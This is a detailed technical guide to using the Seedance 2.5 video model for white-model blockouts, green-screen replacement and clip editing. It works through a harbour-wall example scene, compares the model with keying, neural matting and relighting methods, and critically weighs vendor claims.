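The coarse white model needs only a few objects. A cylinder represents Marit, a tall rectangular block Ines, and a small sphere at the cylinder's left side Marit's lantern. A long slab forms the wall, and a tall cone at the end Marit comes from is the lighthouse. The cone and four short posts serve as reference points for the camera movement.

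The women start 9.6 metres apart and walk at 0.8 metres a second, a slow pace that suits the wind. Each covers 4.8 metres in six seconds, so they pass halfway through. Their paths run a metre apart so that they don't touch, because contact is a harder problem.

The animator places an invisible marker where the women pass and attaches the camera to it, 8 metres away at chest height. The animator then turns the marker 180 degrees between seconds 2 and 10, which moves the camera around it at 22.5 degrees a second. At 8 metres, a 24 mm lens on Blender's standard 36 mm sensor covers a width of 8 × 36 / 24 = 12 metres, so both women are in frame from the start. The 12-second render has 288 frames at 24 frames a second.

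| Time | Camera | Marit | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Over the water, facing the side of the wall | Left of frame, walking right | Right of frame, walking left |
| 6 seconds | On the wall, looking towards the lighthouse | Left of centre, facing the camera | Right of centre, with her back to the camera |
| 12 seconds | Over the water on the other side | Left of frame, walking left | Right of frame, walking right |

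The women pass each other on the wall, but the camera moves round to the other side as they do, so each woman stays on the same side of the screen. The obvious description, "Marit exits right", would therefore have been wrong.

The circle also determines which reference images are useful. The camera films Marit's right side, then her front, then her left. It films Ines's left side, then her back, then her right. Because the shot never shows Ines from the front, she needs a reference image from behind rather than a front portrait.

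With the files uploaded in order, the full prompt could be:

```
GOAL
One continuous 12-second shot. No cuts.

WHITE MODEL
@Video 1 is a coarse blockout. Use only its walking paths,
positions, timing, camera path and framing.
Do not use its grey surfaces, plain shapes, lighting
or empty background.
The cylinder corresponds to Marit.
The rectangular block corresponds to Ines.
The small sphere beside the cylinder corresponds to the Lantern.
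The long slab corresponds to the Harbour Wall.
The tall cone corresponds to the Lighthouse.
The four short posts correspond to iron bollards.

APPEARANCE
@Image 1 (front) and @Image 2 (left side) show the same woman, Marit.
Use her face, grey plait and yellow oilskin.
@Image 3 (back) and @Image 4 (left side) show the same woman, Ines.
Use her hair, blue uniform and cap.
@Image 5 defines the Lantern's shape, brass body and green glass.
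@Image 6 defines the Harbour Wall, the Lighthouse, the sea and
the hand-painted style. Do not use the boats.

ACTION
Marit and Ines walk slowly toward each other in a strong crosswind. Marit carries the Lantern in her left hand throughout. At about 6 seconds they pass, left shoulder to left shoulder, without touching. Ines touches her cap. They walk on, away from each other, and the shot ends with Marit on the left of the frame and Ines on the right.

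LIGHT AND SOUND
Blue-grey dusk. The Lighthouse is dark. The Lantern is the only lamp.
Its pale green light moves with it and falls on Ines as they pass.
Wind, waves and two sets of footsteps.
No music, no speech and no text on screen.
```

The prompt doesn't mention a circle. It repeats the second at which the women pass each other because Ines has to touch her cap then, and the white model can't show that gesture with a rectangular block. The end state repeats which side of the frame each woman is on because Seedance might otherwise swap them in response to "they pass".

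Some of the result will still depend on luck. Each woman fills only about a quarter of the picture's height, so the faces will be small, and the grey video doesn't show how an oilskin moves in the wind. If the first take has the wrong paths, the animator should change the prompt's mappings before rebuilding anything, because swapping the cylinder and the block in the prompt would also cause this.

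For a fine version, the animator would replace the cylinder and block with finished models of the two women, animating their walks and Ines's gesture. In the prompt, the animator would then ask Seedance to preserve the models' forms and poses, and would remove the instruction to exclude plain shapes. This would take much more work, but it would give Seedance a walk to follow.

### ByteDance's demonstrations and the lighting claim

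ByteDance Seed's launch post presents two white-model prompts, which correspond roughly to the two types. The first describes a fairy-tale flight out of a bedroom and back into a picture book. The white model supplies the camera movement, pacing, changes of shot size, paths and blocking, while one image supplies the characters, materials and atmosphere. The prompt lists nine stages, including a dive into the ocean, a swim among manta rays, and a father tucking in a blanket. Even at the maximum length of 30 seconds, the stages would average just over three seconds each.

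The prompt doesn't map any of the shapes to characters. The order of the story may have been enough to identify them, since a shape gliding through the deep just after the dive is probably a manta ray. Leaving out the mapping is riskier in a scene like the harbour wall, where two people are in the same place.

The second prompt turns a white model into a photorealistic car assembly. It tells Seedance 2.5 to keep the white model's structure, part positions, assembly order, motion paths and camera work, and to take only the materials, light and atmosphere from an image. Accuracy is harder to achieve here than in the fairy tale, because an extra bracket would make the assembly wrong, while an extra cloud would do no harm. ByteDance Seed doesn't report the number of parts or a success rate, so the clip shows what Seedance 2.5 can produce but not how often.

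(Anyone copying these prompts should replace the "@Clay Render 1" tag with an ordinary "@Video 1", as in BytePlus's guide.)

ByteDance Seed also claims that Seedance uses the spatial information in a white model to generate lighting that obeys physical laws, including the light's direction, colour temperature and intensity, and the shadows it casts. It is plausible that the spatial information helps, because a grey render shows where the surfaces are and which way they face, and a video model with that information should place shadows better than one working from text.

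The second half of that claim goes too far. Seedance receives only frames and generates what such a scene would probably look like, whereas a conventional renderer calculates light from known lamps and surfaces. The launch post includes no measurements of shadows or brightness. On the harbour wall, the shadow of each bollard should point ahead of Marit as she approaches it and behind her once she has passed, but a beautiful result could easily get this wrong. 中金在线 reports that the production company 柠萌影业 explored using white models to save work on materials and lighting, but gives no results.

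Sources also disagree about how closely the finished video follows the white model's movement. Runware says its finished armchair follows the grey one "frame for frame". Dreamina promises exact timing in a heading on its Maya page, but says further down that the video may not reproduce every frame accurately. BytePlus doesn't promise exact timing. The armchair is close to the easiest possible case, since it is a single rigid object with one smooth movement around it. The ruined city in AIX财经's test, where the buildings largely kept their positions, was also rigid. ByteDance admits to weaknesses in complex motion and interaction, so these two results are a poor guide to how well the women on the wall will walk.

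### How published systems follow 3D structure

ByteDance has not explained how Seedance follows the shapes in a white model, but other developers have published their methods for similar tasks. The systems below show what a video model can do with 3D information and which kinds it needs, though Seedance may work differently.

The most common guide is a depth map, a greyscale video in which the brightness of each pixel records its distance from the camera. A 3D program can export one exactly. To feed it to a model that already generates good video, developers often attach a second, smaller network, an approach that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced for still images in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). In simplified form, the combined network computes

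*h*′ = *h* + *Z*(*g*(*c*))

where *h* is what the main network has worked out at some layer, *c* is the guide, *g* is the added network, and *Z* is a connecting layer whose weights start at zero. At first the guide therefore has no effect and the model works as before. During training, *Z* gradually lets through whatever helps the model match the guide.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), a system that turns simulator footage into realistic video for training robots and self-driving cars, has several such branches. One reads depth, one reads edges, one reads a map of which region belongs to which object, and one reads a blurred copy of the video. The user can give each branch a different weight at each place and time:

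*h*′ = *h* + Σ *wᵢ*(*x*, *y*, *t*) · *gᵢ*(*cᵢ*)

Weighting edges heavily on a robot arm keeps its outline, while a loose region map lets the kitchen behind it change. Adjusting these weights is much like choosing between fine and coarse control. A high weight on edges suits a finished character, but it would also preserve the shape of a cylinder used as a rough stand-in. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer2.5*, released later in 2025, uses the same approach with a network about 3.5 times smaller. Seedance users can't set these weights and have to describe the difference in words.

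The published method most similar to the coarse white model is probably *CineMaster* (2025), by Wang, Luo, Shi and colleagues, some of them at Kuaishou. The user places a 3D box for each object and moves the boxes and a virtual camera through the scene. The software renders the boxes as depth maps and gives these to the video model, along with the camera's path and a label for each box, such as "car". In Seedance, the user has to label the objects in the prompt, and the model receives the camera's path only as changes from frame to frame. *CineMaster* should therefore be less likely to confuse an armchair rotating on a turntable with a camera circling the armchair.

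A depth map records how far away a surface is but not which part of the surface it is, so a spinning ball has the same depth map as a ball at rest. *Diffusion as Shader* (Gu, Yan, Lu et al., 2025) addresses this with 3D tracks. The method covers the surfaces in the scene with points and colours each point according to its position in the first frame, and the point keeps that colour wherever it moves. If a spot on Marit's sleeve started out purple, it would still be purple after the camera had gone round her, which guides the model to put the same fold of cloth there.

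The first frame is a finished picture that supplies the appearance. The same tracks let the researchers turn untextured animated models into video, change a camera path, copy motion from another clip and move single objects. They built the system on an existing video model with fewer than 10,000 videos and three days of training on eight high-end chips, so adding this sort of control to a capable model is evidently not very expensive.

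Another option is to render the guide in full colour. In *GEN3C* (2025), Ren, Shen, Huang and colleagues estimate depth from one or more photographs and use it to place the pixels as coloured points in 3D space. They then render those points along the new camera path, and the video model fills the holes where the photographs didn't show a surface. This works well when pictures of the location already exist, whereas a white model can be built without any.

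Seedance could convert a white model into depth maps internally, or it could have learned from many pairs of grey and finished videos. One small clue is that, according to BytePlus's guide, a coarse white model can pass on changes in the direction and brightness of the light, both of which a depth map would discard. If the guide is right, Seedance must be using more than distance from the grey frames.

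## Replacing a green screen

A white model stands in for performers who don't exist yet, while green-screen footage already has the actors' performance but lacks the surroundings. In a live-action version of the harbour shot, an actor playing Marit would walk across a studio in her yellow oilskin, carrying the brass lantern with the green glass. A compositor would normally key out the green screen and put a picture of the harbour behind her. Seedance 2.5 instead regenerates the whole picture with the harbour in it.

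### Keying one hair

Keying software gives each pixel an opacity from 0 (only screen) to 1 (only actor), using the compositing equation:

*C* = *aF* + (1 − *a*)*B*

Here *C* is the colour the camera recorded, *F* is the actor's own colour, *B* is the screen's colour and *a* is the opacity. Once the software has *a* and *F*, it can swap *B* for a new background *N*.

Suppose a loose brown hair covers half of one pixel, so *a* = 0.5. The colours below are amounts of light from 0 to 1.

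| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair (*F*) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Green screen (*B*) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Recorded pixel (*C*) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.105 |
| Dusk sky (*N*) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correct composite | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.255 |

The software starts with only the recorded pixel and a good estimate of the screen's colour. From the pixel's three colour values, it has to calculate four numbers, the hair's opacity and its three colour values. An olive-green hair of about (0.16, 0.30, 0.09) covering 80% of the pixel would have produced the same recording. The software returns brown because it is designed on the assumption that actors aren't green.

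A traditional way to apply that assumption is to measure how far green exceeds the larger of red and blue. The excess is 0.45 on the bare screen and 0.21 on this pixel, so the screen's share of the pixel is 0.21 / 0.45, or 47%. That puts the hair's opacity at 53%, close to the true 50%.

### Spill and lost detail

A green screen also reflects green light onto the actor's cheeks and shoulders. This spill becomes part of *F*, so even a perfect matte doesn't remove it. Software usually suppresses spill by capping the green in each pixel. If the cap is the average of red and blue, Marit's yellow oilskin, at (0.80, 0.65, 0.10), drops to 0.45 in green and turns orange. A cap at the larger of red and blue doesn't change the coat, but it can leave a green tinge on her skin.

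The lantern is harder still, because the software removes its green glass along with the screen. A blue screen would solve that, but it would cause the same problem with Ines's blue uniform.

Fine detail gets lost in several ways. If the software calculates the right opacity for the hair but keeps the recorded colour, the pixel becomes (0.225, 0.355, 0.278) against the dusk sky, which shows as a green fringe. If it rounds the opacity down to 0, the hair disappears. Compositors often raise the contrast of a matte to hide wrinkles in the screen, which pushes half-transparent pixels towards 0 or 1. Many video files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so four neighbouring pixels share one colour before keying begins.

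Dreamina's *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5* (2026) advises lighting the screen evenly and avoiding clothes close to its colour, and says that hair and transparent objects often need masking by hand. The page promotes Seedance 2.5 as the alternative, but these complaints about green screens are fair.

One great advantage of keying is that it leaves the actor's face as the camera recorded it, apart from spill correction and grading, because *C* equals *F* wherever she is fully opaque. For the same reason, keying can't turn studio light into dusk or make her hair blow in the wind, so someone has to plan those effects on set or add them later.

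### What ByteDance says the model does

In its launch post, ByteDance Seed says that Seedance 2.5 can replace the background while keeping the main subject "intact". It also says that the subject's hair, walking rhythm and lighting, and the direction their clothes flutter, all respond to the new surroundings.

A compositor couldn't take both statements literally. If the rhythm of Marit's walk changes, her feet land at different moments and probably in different places. "Intact" presumably means viewers will recognise the same person doing the same thing. 凤凰网科技 more accurately describes the feature as re-rendering the effects on the person to suit the scene.

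Seedance therefore generates plausible pixels for hair in a crosswind at dusk, instead of mixing the recorded brown with a new sky. It could also show the sea through the lantern's glass and cast green light on the oilskin, both of which would take a compositor considerable work. But it would also generate new images of the oilskin and the face instead of keeping the recorded ones.

The green-screen clip can be the source video for an edit or a motion reference for a new video, and ByteDance's material tends not to distinguish clearly between the two. In Chinese coverage, 爱范儿's *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026) lists green-screen editing, while 张's *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速* lists green-screen reference.

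Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 Green Screen Reference AI Video Generator* describes using the clip as a motion reference. It recommends this for actions that are hard to put into words, such as a hand turning a product, and advises good light, stable framing and simple clothes. The footage doesn't need to look cinematic. As with any motion reference, the model may generate a new face if it isn't also given a photograph of the actor.

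The prompts on Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 Green Screen to AI Video* include an instruction to preserve "the core composition and subject intent". The model could follow that instruction and still change the actor's face. A production that needs the same actor has to name her face, hair and costume as things to preserve, and should start the prompt with an instruction to edit.

### The football-training prompt

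The launch post illustrates green-screen editing with a 15-second football story. It begins "Using @Video 1, render the green-screen background, obstacles, wardrobe, and supporting characters", then divides the clip into three stages:

| Seconds | New setting | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Outdoor training | Obstacles become rocks, bricks, tyres and wooden crates |
| 4 to 10 | Locker room | Friends encourage the player |
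| 10 to 15 | International match | Training poles become defenders and a goalkeeper, and the player scores |

The first stage is the closest to an ordinary effects shot. The obstacles in the studio already mark where the player has to turn, so Seedance can put a crate where each one stood. But if a crate is wider than the obstacle it replaces, the player's foot or the ball may pass through the crate's corner unless the model changes his path.

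The locker room no longer matches the activity, and the prompt doesn't specify what the player is doing during these six seconds. If he pauses in the source video, friends can gather round him. If he is still dribbling, the model has to either show him dribbling through a locker room or drop the filmed action.

Seedance has to invent the most in the third stage. A training pole stands still, so the model has to generate the defender's lunge and the goalkeeper's dive, and make both fit the movements of a player who was reacting to a pole. It also has to generate a goal being scored, with the ball crossing the line and the net moving. ByteDance admits that Seedance is weak at contact between several moving people.

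The prompt lists the wardrobe among the things to render but doesn't describe any clothes or include a reference image, so Seedance has to choose the training kit and the match shirt. The prompt also has no instruction to preserve the player's face. Seedance can make an entertaining advertisement with this freedom, but a studio with an approved costume and a contracted actor would need to specify much more. ByteDance Seed doesn't report how many attempts the clip took.

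### BytePlus's more cautious template

A week later, BytePlus published a background-replacement template on fal that permits far less. It has five parts:

1. The goal names the background to replace and the environment that should replace it.
2. The source video is the "sole editing master" and defines the people, foreground objects, action, composition, camera and order of events.
3. A reference image supplies only the new setting's layout, materials, depth of field, colour and direction of light. The prompt excludes any people in it.
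4. The scope limits the edit to the area outside the subject's silhouette and protects the face, hair, clothes, expression, position, size and movement.
5. The last part keeps the original timing and occlusion, meaning which things pass in front of others.

In BytePlus's example, a person raises an arm in front of a light grey background, which becomes a greenhouse in daylight. The prompt is to keep nearly everything about the person the same, which rules out most of the changes that ByteDance advertises. It doesn't specify whether greenhouse light may fall on the face. BytePlus allows the skin tone to respond naturally in another of the guide's prompts, which turns a wall's blue light orange.

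The template protects the silhouette only through a written instruction. Scenario lists no mask or region input, so the user can't draw the boundary between the subject and the background. A pixel half covered by hair contains some of both.

A prompt for the harbour shot can combine the two approaches by listing the changes it allows:

```
Edit @Video 1. Replace only the green screen with the Harbour Wall
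at dusk from @Image 1.

@Video 1 is the sole editing master. It defines Marit, the Lantern,
the action, framing, camera movement and timing.
@Image 1 defines only the wall, the sea, the sky and the direction
of the light. Do not use the boats.

Keep Marit's face, expression, grey plait, yellow oilskin, position, size and every step from @Video 1. The Lantern's green glass is not part of the green screen, and the sea is visible through it.

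Allow only these changes to Marit:
- Blue-grey dusk light on her skin and clothes.
- Pale green light from the Lantern on her left sleeve.
- Loose hair and the hem of the oilskin moving in the wind.
Remove green light reflected from the studio screen.
Keep the original sound unchanged.
```

If the first result changes her face or walk, it makes sense to cut the line about wind, because asking for a moving hem may lead Seedance to alter the legs beneath it.

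### A presenter in front of a grey wall

The background in the source video doesn't have to be green. In Runware's *Editing video with Seedance 2.5*, a presenter speaks in front of a plain grey studio wall, and the edit moves her to a bright open-plan office. The prompt is to keep her clothes, gestures and lip movements, replace the wall with softly blurred desks and large windows, and subtly relight her edges.

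The rule used on the hair pixel would fail on that grey wall. Grey contains equal red, green and blue, so its excess of green is zero, as it is for brown hair or a black jacket. Seedance can use other evidence, such as a person's shape and movement against the wall. A grey wall also reflects no green light onto her face. Grey may therefore be the better choice for a shot that will certainly go to Seedance, but filming on green allows an ordinary key if the result disappoints.

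Runware says the presenter's delivery and lip movements come through "untouched". But it sells access to the model, and it reports neither a measurement nor the number of attempts. The requested edit is also modest, with no wind, walking or new objects to touch. The example supports the claim that Seedance can replace a plain background without a matte, but it gives little evidence of whether a footballer filmed alone can convincingly appear to dodge defenders added later.

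Runware overstates the result of another edit, which changes a café from an overcast afternoon to a warm dusk. It says the edit "kept every pixel of the performance", but the edit put golden light on a woman's face, which changed the pixels there.

### What the actor may lose

Regenerating the actor makes her fit the scene better. An actor filmed in flat studio light and keyed onto a sunset often looks pasted on, even with a perfect matte, because the light on her comes from the wrong place. Seedance can change the light, edges, shadows and loose cloth together. In a wide shot, few viewers would notice if this moved a fold in her sleeve.

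In a closer shot, the same freedom can change the performance. An actor might hold a look for half a second before answering, or smile with one side of her mouth. Seedance has to reproduce these details from a compressed version of the video. In Seedance 1.0's compressed grid, an eye 32 pixels wide would span only two positions. ByteDance may have improved the encoder since, but the decoder still has to rebuild the eye, and a small error could change where the actor seems to be looking.

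Buttons, embroidery and badges on costumes have the same problem. Scenario warns that logos and other text are unreliable, so the badge on Ines's cap might change even if her face doesn't.

Revisions are also riskier with Seedance, because moving the lighthouse a little to the left means generating the actor again too, whereas with a key it changes only the background. Scenario offers no seed, the number that normally lets a user repeat the same random starting noise. Cloudflare accepts one but doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce a result. A director may approve the face in the second take and the harbour in the fifth, and have no simple way to combine them.

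Continuity across a scene is also harder. BytePlus recommends source videos under 20 seconds for edits, so a long conversation would need several generations. Each could vary the position of a bollard or the actor's hairline. A compositor would normally use the same background plate, or matching ones, throughout the scene. (A production should also check before the shoot that its host accepts real faces.)

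### Does Seedance return a matte?

None of the documented interfaces examined here returns one. Cloudflare and Runware each return a link to a single finished video. The choice of file format doesn't change this, since Runware offers only MP4 and MOV.

EvoLink's *Seedance 2.5 Video Edit*, documentation from a company that resells access, recommends the MOV option for grading, keying and compositing, and lists its format as H.264 with yuv444p colour. Unlike some professional MOV files, this format can't store transparency, because it has one channel for brightness, two for colour and none for opacity. The "444" means that every pixel keeps its own colour information, which helps with thin hair. The format stores only 8 bits per channel, or 256 levels, so a strong grade may produce visible bands in a dusk sky.

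Other generators can produce video with a transparent background. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with transparent backgrounds*, a download contains one video of the foreground and another of its alpha channel, which serves as the matte. Seedance users need another tool to get something similar. VideoBGRemover's *AI-generated video workflow* advertises background removal for finished Seedance clips, with export to ProRes 4444, a professional format that can store opacity.

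A flattened video limits what a compositor can do next. In the hair example, the finished pixel would be (0.25, 0.235, 0.255), and the file doesn't record how much of it is hair. If the director wants a darker sky, the compositor has to separate brown hair from grey-blue cloud, which is harder than separating it from green. Adding a boat behind Marit or fog between her and the lighthouse would also require a new matte.

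An editor complained about a similar loss in *Generative extend for ProRes 4444 alpha clips?* (2025), a post on Adobe's user forum. The editor had saved a keyed talking head with transparency so they could still change the background, but Adobe's tool for lengthening clips filled the transparent area with black.

Pasting the originally filmed face over Seedance's version may not work either. BytePlus says an edited clip isn't guaranteed to match its source frame by frame, and its length can differ by about 0.3 seconds, or seven frames at 24 frames a second. Cloudflare fixes the output at 24, so footage shot at 25 for European television wouldn't line up even if every movement matched.

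Resolution can be another obstacle. Runware offers edits at 480p or 720p, and a 4K plate edited at 720p would come back with only a ninth of its pixels. Scenario offers 4K in 10-bit HEVC, which allows finer steps of brightness than EvoLink's MOV, but its output still includes no matte.

A compositor could avoid these problems by having Seedance generate only the empty harbour and keying the actor over it. This works best with a fixed camera. If the camera moves, the background has to move with it. A white model made from the tracked camera path could guide that movement, but small errors would still make Marit's feet appear to slide along the wall. The compositor could also ask Seedance to change her hair and light but leave the green screen in place, then key the result. That would restore a matte, but for the regenerated actor rather than the filmed one.

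### Neural keyers and relighting models

Neural keyers keep the compositing equation but use a trained network to estimate its unknowns. CorridorKey, which the American studio Corridor Digital released in 2026, takes a green-screen frame and a rough mask. It estimates the opacity and the actor's own colour, including in blurred and half-transparent areas. For the hair pixel, the ideal output would be an opacity of 0.5 and the colour brown. The compositor can still use the camera's original pixels wherever the actor is opaque.

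MatAnyone, a research system published by Peiqing Yang and colleagues in 2025, doesn't need a coloured screen. The user marks the person in the first frame, and the system tracks them through the clip, using its memory of earlier frames to keep the matte steady. It would suit a clip with Runware's grey wall, or a finished Seedance clip that needs a matte. Neither system changes the lighting on a coat to match an outdoor scene at dusk.

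Relighting models address that part. On a dull surface, the recorded colour is roughly the surface's own colour multiplied by the light falling on it:

*F* = *A* × *L*

Under white studio light, the oilskin is bright yellow, with RGB values of (0.80, 0.65, 0.10). Under a dusk light of (0.35, 0.40, 0.55), it should be a dark olive, about (0.28, 0.26, 0.055). Keying out the green screen leaves the oilskin bright yellow. A relighting model is meant to change the light, *L*, without changing the surface color, *A*.

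NVIDIA's DiffusionRenderer (2025) first estimates properties such as surface colour, orientation and roughness from a video, then generates the video under new lighting. Light-A-Video (2025) adapts a still-image relighting model to video and uses a video model to reduce flicker between frames. Lumen (2025) is the most similar to Seedance's green-screen feature, because it replaces the background and relights the person at the same time. Its training data includes computer-generated pairs of clips showing the same foreground in different light.

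These relighting models also generate new pixels, so they can damage a face too, but they have the advantage that they only need to change the lighting. If the relit frames line up with the originals, a compositor can apply just the broad changes in brightness and colour to the camera footage, keeping the original skin texture. This is much harder with Seedance because it also changes hair, cloth and gait.

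| Method | What it changes about the actor | Matte | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | Edges and spill | Yes | Compositor supplies them |
| Neural keyer | Edges and spill, with better estimates | Yes | Compositor supplies them |
| Relighting model | Light, with some risk to detail | Usually needs a separate tool | Some models generate them |
| Seedance 2.5 | Potentially everything | No | Generated with the actor |

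No published test appears to compare all four methods on the same footage, so the choice has to depend on what each can change and which changes are acceptable in the shot.

### Choosing a method for four kinds of shot

For a talking head, an ordinary or neural key is usually the best choice because the presenter mostly stays in one place and the background often changes later. Runware recommends Seedance for showing one spokesperson in several settings, but Seedance would generate a new version of her face for each setting, while a single key would put the same performance in all of them. Seedance makes more sense for a one-off video already shot against an ordinary wall, if the background won't need to change again.

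A wide stunt shot is a better candidate for Seedance, because the performer's face is small and much of what makes a fall believable is dust, moving cloth and matching light. The action still needs checking, because fast movement and contact are difficult for the model. If the performer's exact landing is the point of the shot, the production should key the real fall and generate only the surroundings. Footage filmed on green can be used for either method.

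The choice for a product depends mostly on its label and material. BytePlus recommends combining generation with post-production when product specifications must be completely accurate. A matt box with printed text should therefore come from keyed footage or a 3D render, and Seedance can generate the background. Glass is harder to key because the green screen shows through it and reflects off it. A 3D render with its own matte avoids that problem, while a Seedance edit may be enough for a quick concept if a glass bottle's exact shape and label don't matter yet.

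In a close-up of a lead actor, the face should be real camera footage. A neural keyer can help with the hair, and a relighting model can guide the grade. Seedance can generate the blurred harbour behind her, since a misplaced bollard there would matter much less than a change to her glance. For Marit, I would also give the actor a lantern with clear glass and colour the glass green afterwards.

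## Changing the picture or sound of an existing clip

Seedance 2.5 can edit a finished clip from a written instruction. It can colour a lantern's glass green, remove a boat, move the camera or take out the music. Replacing a background is a large edit of this type. A small edit puts more at risk, because nearly everything in the clip is already right and Seedance may change parts that should stay the same.

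### Writing the instruction

Suppose the 12-second harbour shot comes back from the white model with good walks and a good camera movement, but a fishing boat from the reference picture floats behind the women. The prompt had already excluded the boats, so a second attempt might include one again and lose the walks as well. An edit on the general pattern in BytePlus's guide on fal would read:

```
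Edit @Video 1. Remove the fishing boat throughout the clip.

@Video 1 is the sole editing master. It defines Marit, Ines,
the Harbour Wall, the action, framing, camera movement,
order of events and sound.

Change only the boat, its reflection and its wake.
Fill the space with the sea and sky behind them.

Keep Marit, Ines, the Lantern, the Lighthouse, the bollards,
the dusk light, the camera movement and all sound unchanged.
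```

Naming the video as the sole master matters most when the edit also includes reference images. A picture of a new lamp may also include a desk and will have its own camera angle. By naming the video as the master, you tell Seedance to take the desk and camera angle from the video instead. The image still needs its own line in the prompt, like any other reference.

The third paragraph sets the boundary in space, and the user can set it only in words. Landmarks are safer than "left" and "right" in this shot because the camera travels halfway round the women. If there were two boats, "the boat nearest the Lighthouse" would still identify one of them after the camera had moved.

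The final list is useful even after "change only the boat". Runware's *Editing video* warns that without one, the model tends to change more than the user asked for. Runware also recommends describing both ends of a change. "From a grey afternoon to an amber dusk" gives both the existing look and the intended one, while "make it warmer" could mean anything from a slight tint to a sunset.

### When an edit comes back as a new clip

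According to *Seedance 2.5*, a guide from Morphic, another company that hosts the model, a loosely worded edit request occasionally produces a completely new clip. A service may accept the same video as the source for an edit, as a motion reference or as the start of an extension. If the user doesn't choose one of these, the wording of the prompt determines how the service uses the video.

Runware recommends starting an editing prompt with a verb such as "edit", "remove", "replace" or "relight". The prompt "Marit and Ines on the harbour wall at dusk, with no boat" describes a video rather than a change to one, so Seedance could satisfy it by copying the motion from the source and generating two new women.

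Several hosts also let the user select the task directly. Runway has an Edit mode, Morphic a Task Type setting, and Runware an `operation` field that accepts the value `edit`. EvoLink has a dedicated editing service but still requires the prompt to state that the task is an edit. Scenario offers no such choice, so careful prompt wording matters most there.

### Removing and replacing objects

Runware gives an example of removing a delivery scooter that stands at the kerb in front of a bakery while the camera moves slowly past. The prompt specifies more cobblestones and kerb to fill the gap. The moving camera helps a little because it may show some of the hidden ground from another angle. With a fixed camera, Seedance has to invent everything behind the scooter, which is harmless for cobblestones but a problem if the scooter hides a shop sign.

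Objects also affect other parts of the picture. A boat has a reflection and a wake, and a passer-by has a shadow. Objects can also affect how actors move. If Ines steps around a bollard and an edit removes the bollard, she will swerve for no visible reason unless Seedance changes her walk.

A replacement object has to appear and move as the original did. In BytePlus's example, a white folding desk lamp replaces a yellow one. The prompt asks for exactly one lamp, which must follow the old lamp's path and speed and match each of its appearances and exits, each turn of its arm and each moment when a hand covers it. Morphic says users tend to forget this part of the prompt, and that without it "you get the right frame and the wrong rhythm."

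For the harbour shot, replacing Marit's lantern might need these lines:

```
The copper lamp in @Image 1 inherits every movement of the Lantern,
including its swing, its path and its changes of speed.
Marit's coat hides it at the same moments.
There is exactly one lamp throughout.
```

The instruction can still contradict itself if the new object requires a different grip. In its prompt, BytePlus tells Seedance not to modify the hands that touch the lamp, which works if both lamps have similar arms. But Marit's lantern hangs from a ring over her fingers, and she would have to close her fist to hold a lamp with a side handle. The user can either pick a lamp that she can hold the same way or allow her hand to change.

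### Relighting and restyling

A relighting prompt should describe what happens to each light. If the harbour changes from dusk to night, the lantern becomes the brightest thing in the picture, and its green light should reach further up Marit's sleeve. An instruction to keep "the light on Marit" unchanged would prevent that. BytePlus's prompt for turning a wall's blue light orange therefore changes the area the wall illuminates as well as the wall itself.

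Restyling changes the look of the whole picture but keeps the motion. Runware turns its café scene into a watercolour with loose ink outlines and visible paper, and advises limiting the prompt to palette, line and texture. Naming a specific style, such as 1970s film stock, works more reliably than using the word "artistic".

Changing the picture of an existing clip resembles rotoscoping, in which artists draw over filmed frames. The result may move too smoothly for hand-drawn animation, where artists often make one drawing for every two frames. An editing program can reproduce that timing exactly by showing every second frame twice, so there is little reason to ask Seedance for it.

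### How precise a timestamp range is

ByteDance's own accounts of timestamps differ in emphasis. ByteDance Seed advertises "precise content editing via timestamps" and says users can modify characters, actions or plot within specific stretches of a finished clip. BytePlus describes a timestamp range as a time budget, not an exact edit point. In practice, "4 to 7 seconds" will usually put the change in roughly the right place, but the change may not start exactly at frame 96.

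BytePlus distinguishes three ways to write a time:

| Form | Suitable use | Example for the harbour shot |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Giving an event a share of the clip | From 5 to 7 seconds, Ines touches her cap |
| Single point | One important moment | At 6 seconds, a wave breaks over the wall |
| Delay | One event that follows another | Two seconds after they pass, the Lighthouse lights up |

Time ranges should follow each other without overlapping. BytePlus recommends one-second precision only where a handoff, entrance, transition or beat needs it. Seedance has more freedom when a range contains too little. Too much can lead to extra cuts or missing events, and asking for three actions in one second doesn't work.

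The prompt also has to specify what happens when the time range ends. Runware adds two forks of lightning to a storm between seconds 2 and 4, then asks for a return to the same dim light as before. BytePlus's prompt for the orange wall light has no such instruction, so the light could snap back to blue at second 7 or fade. Users who care which happens should specify it in the prompt.

Returning to the original footage is harder after a change of action. If a director wants Ines to wave instead of touching her cap, her arm has to start and finish where it does in the source. Otherwise it will jump when the edited range ends, or Seedance will carry the change into the rest of the shot. The director could write in the prompt that her hand is back at her side by second 7, if it is in the original. For a change of expression, BytePlus recommends describing two to four visible cues, such as gaze,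 breathing and hand movement, instead of just writing "tense" or "warm".

An editor can also keep most of the original by taking only the changed seconds from the result. This works best if those seconds start and end at existing cuts. In a continuous shot, a slight difference in Marit's position would show as a jump at both joins.

### Changing only the camera path

ByteDance Seed's launch post includes a prompt for changing the camera in a 15-second breakfast scene. It starts by asking Seedance to keep the characters, actions and visual style, and to adjust only the camera movement. The new path has four parts:

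| Seconds | Camera movement |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Skims past the pan like a tiny drone, follows the popping toast and swings quickly to the coffee |
| 4 to 7 | Moves in and along the rim of the pan, following an egg as it flips and lands |
| 7 to 11 | Rises quickly to look straight down, then descends across the plate and keys |
| 11 to 15 | Follows the hands in a handheld close-up, moves in on the breakfast and pulls back to show two people |

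Changing the camera's movement takes much more than reframing, because Seedance has to generate views that the source may not contain and keep them consistent with the ones already filmed. A camera looking straight down shows the tops of objects that the source may have shown only from the side, and one skimming past the pan may show the far side of the kitchen.

The times in the camera plan must also match the action in the source clip. If the toast pops at second 6 in the original, the camera can't follow it during the first four seconds unless Seedance moves the event, which would break the instruction to keep the actions unchanged. Noting when each action happens before writing the camera plan helps avoid this conflict.

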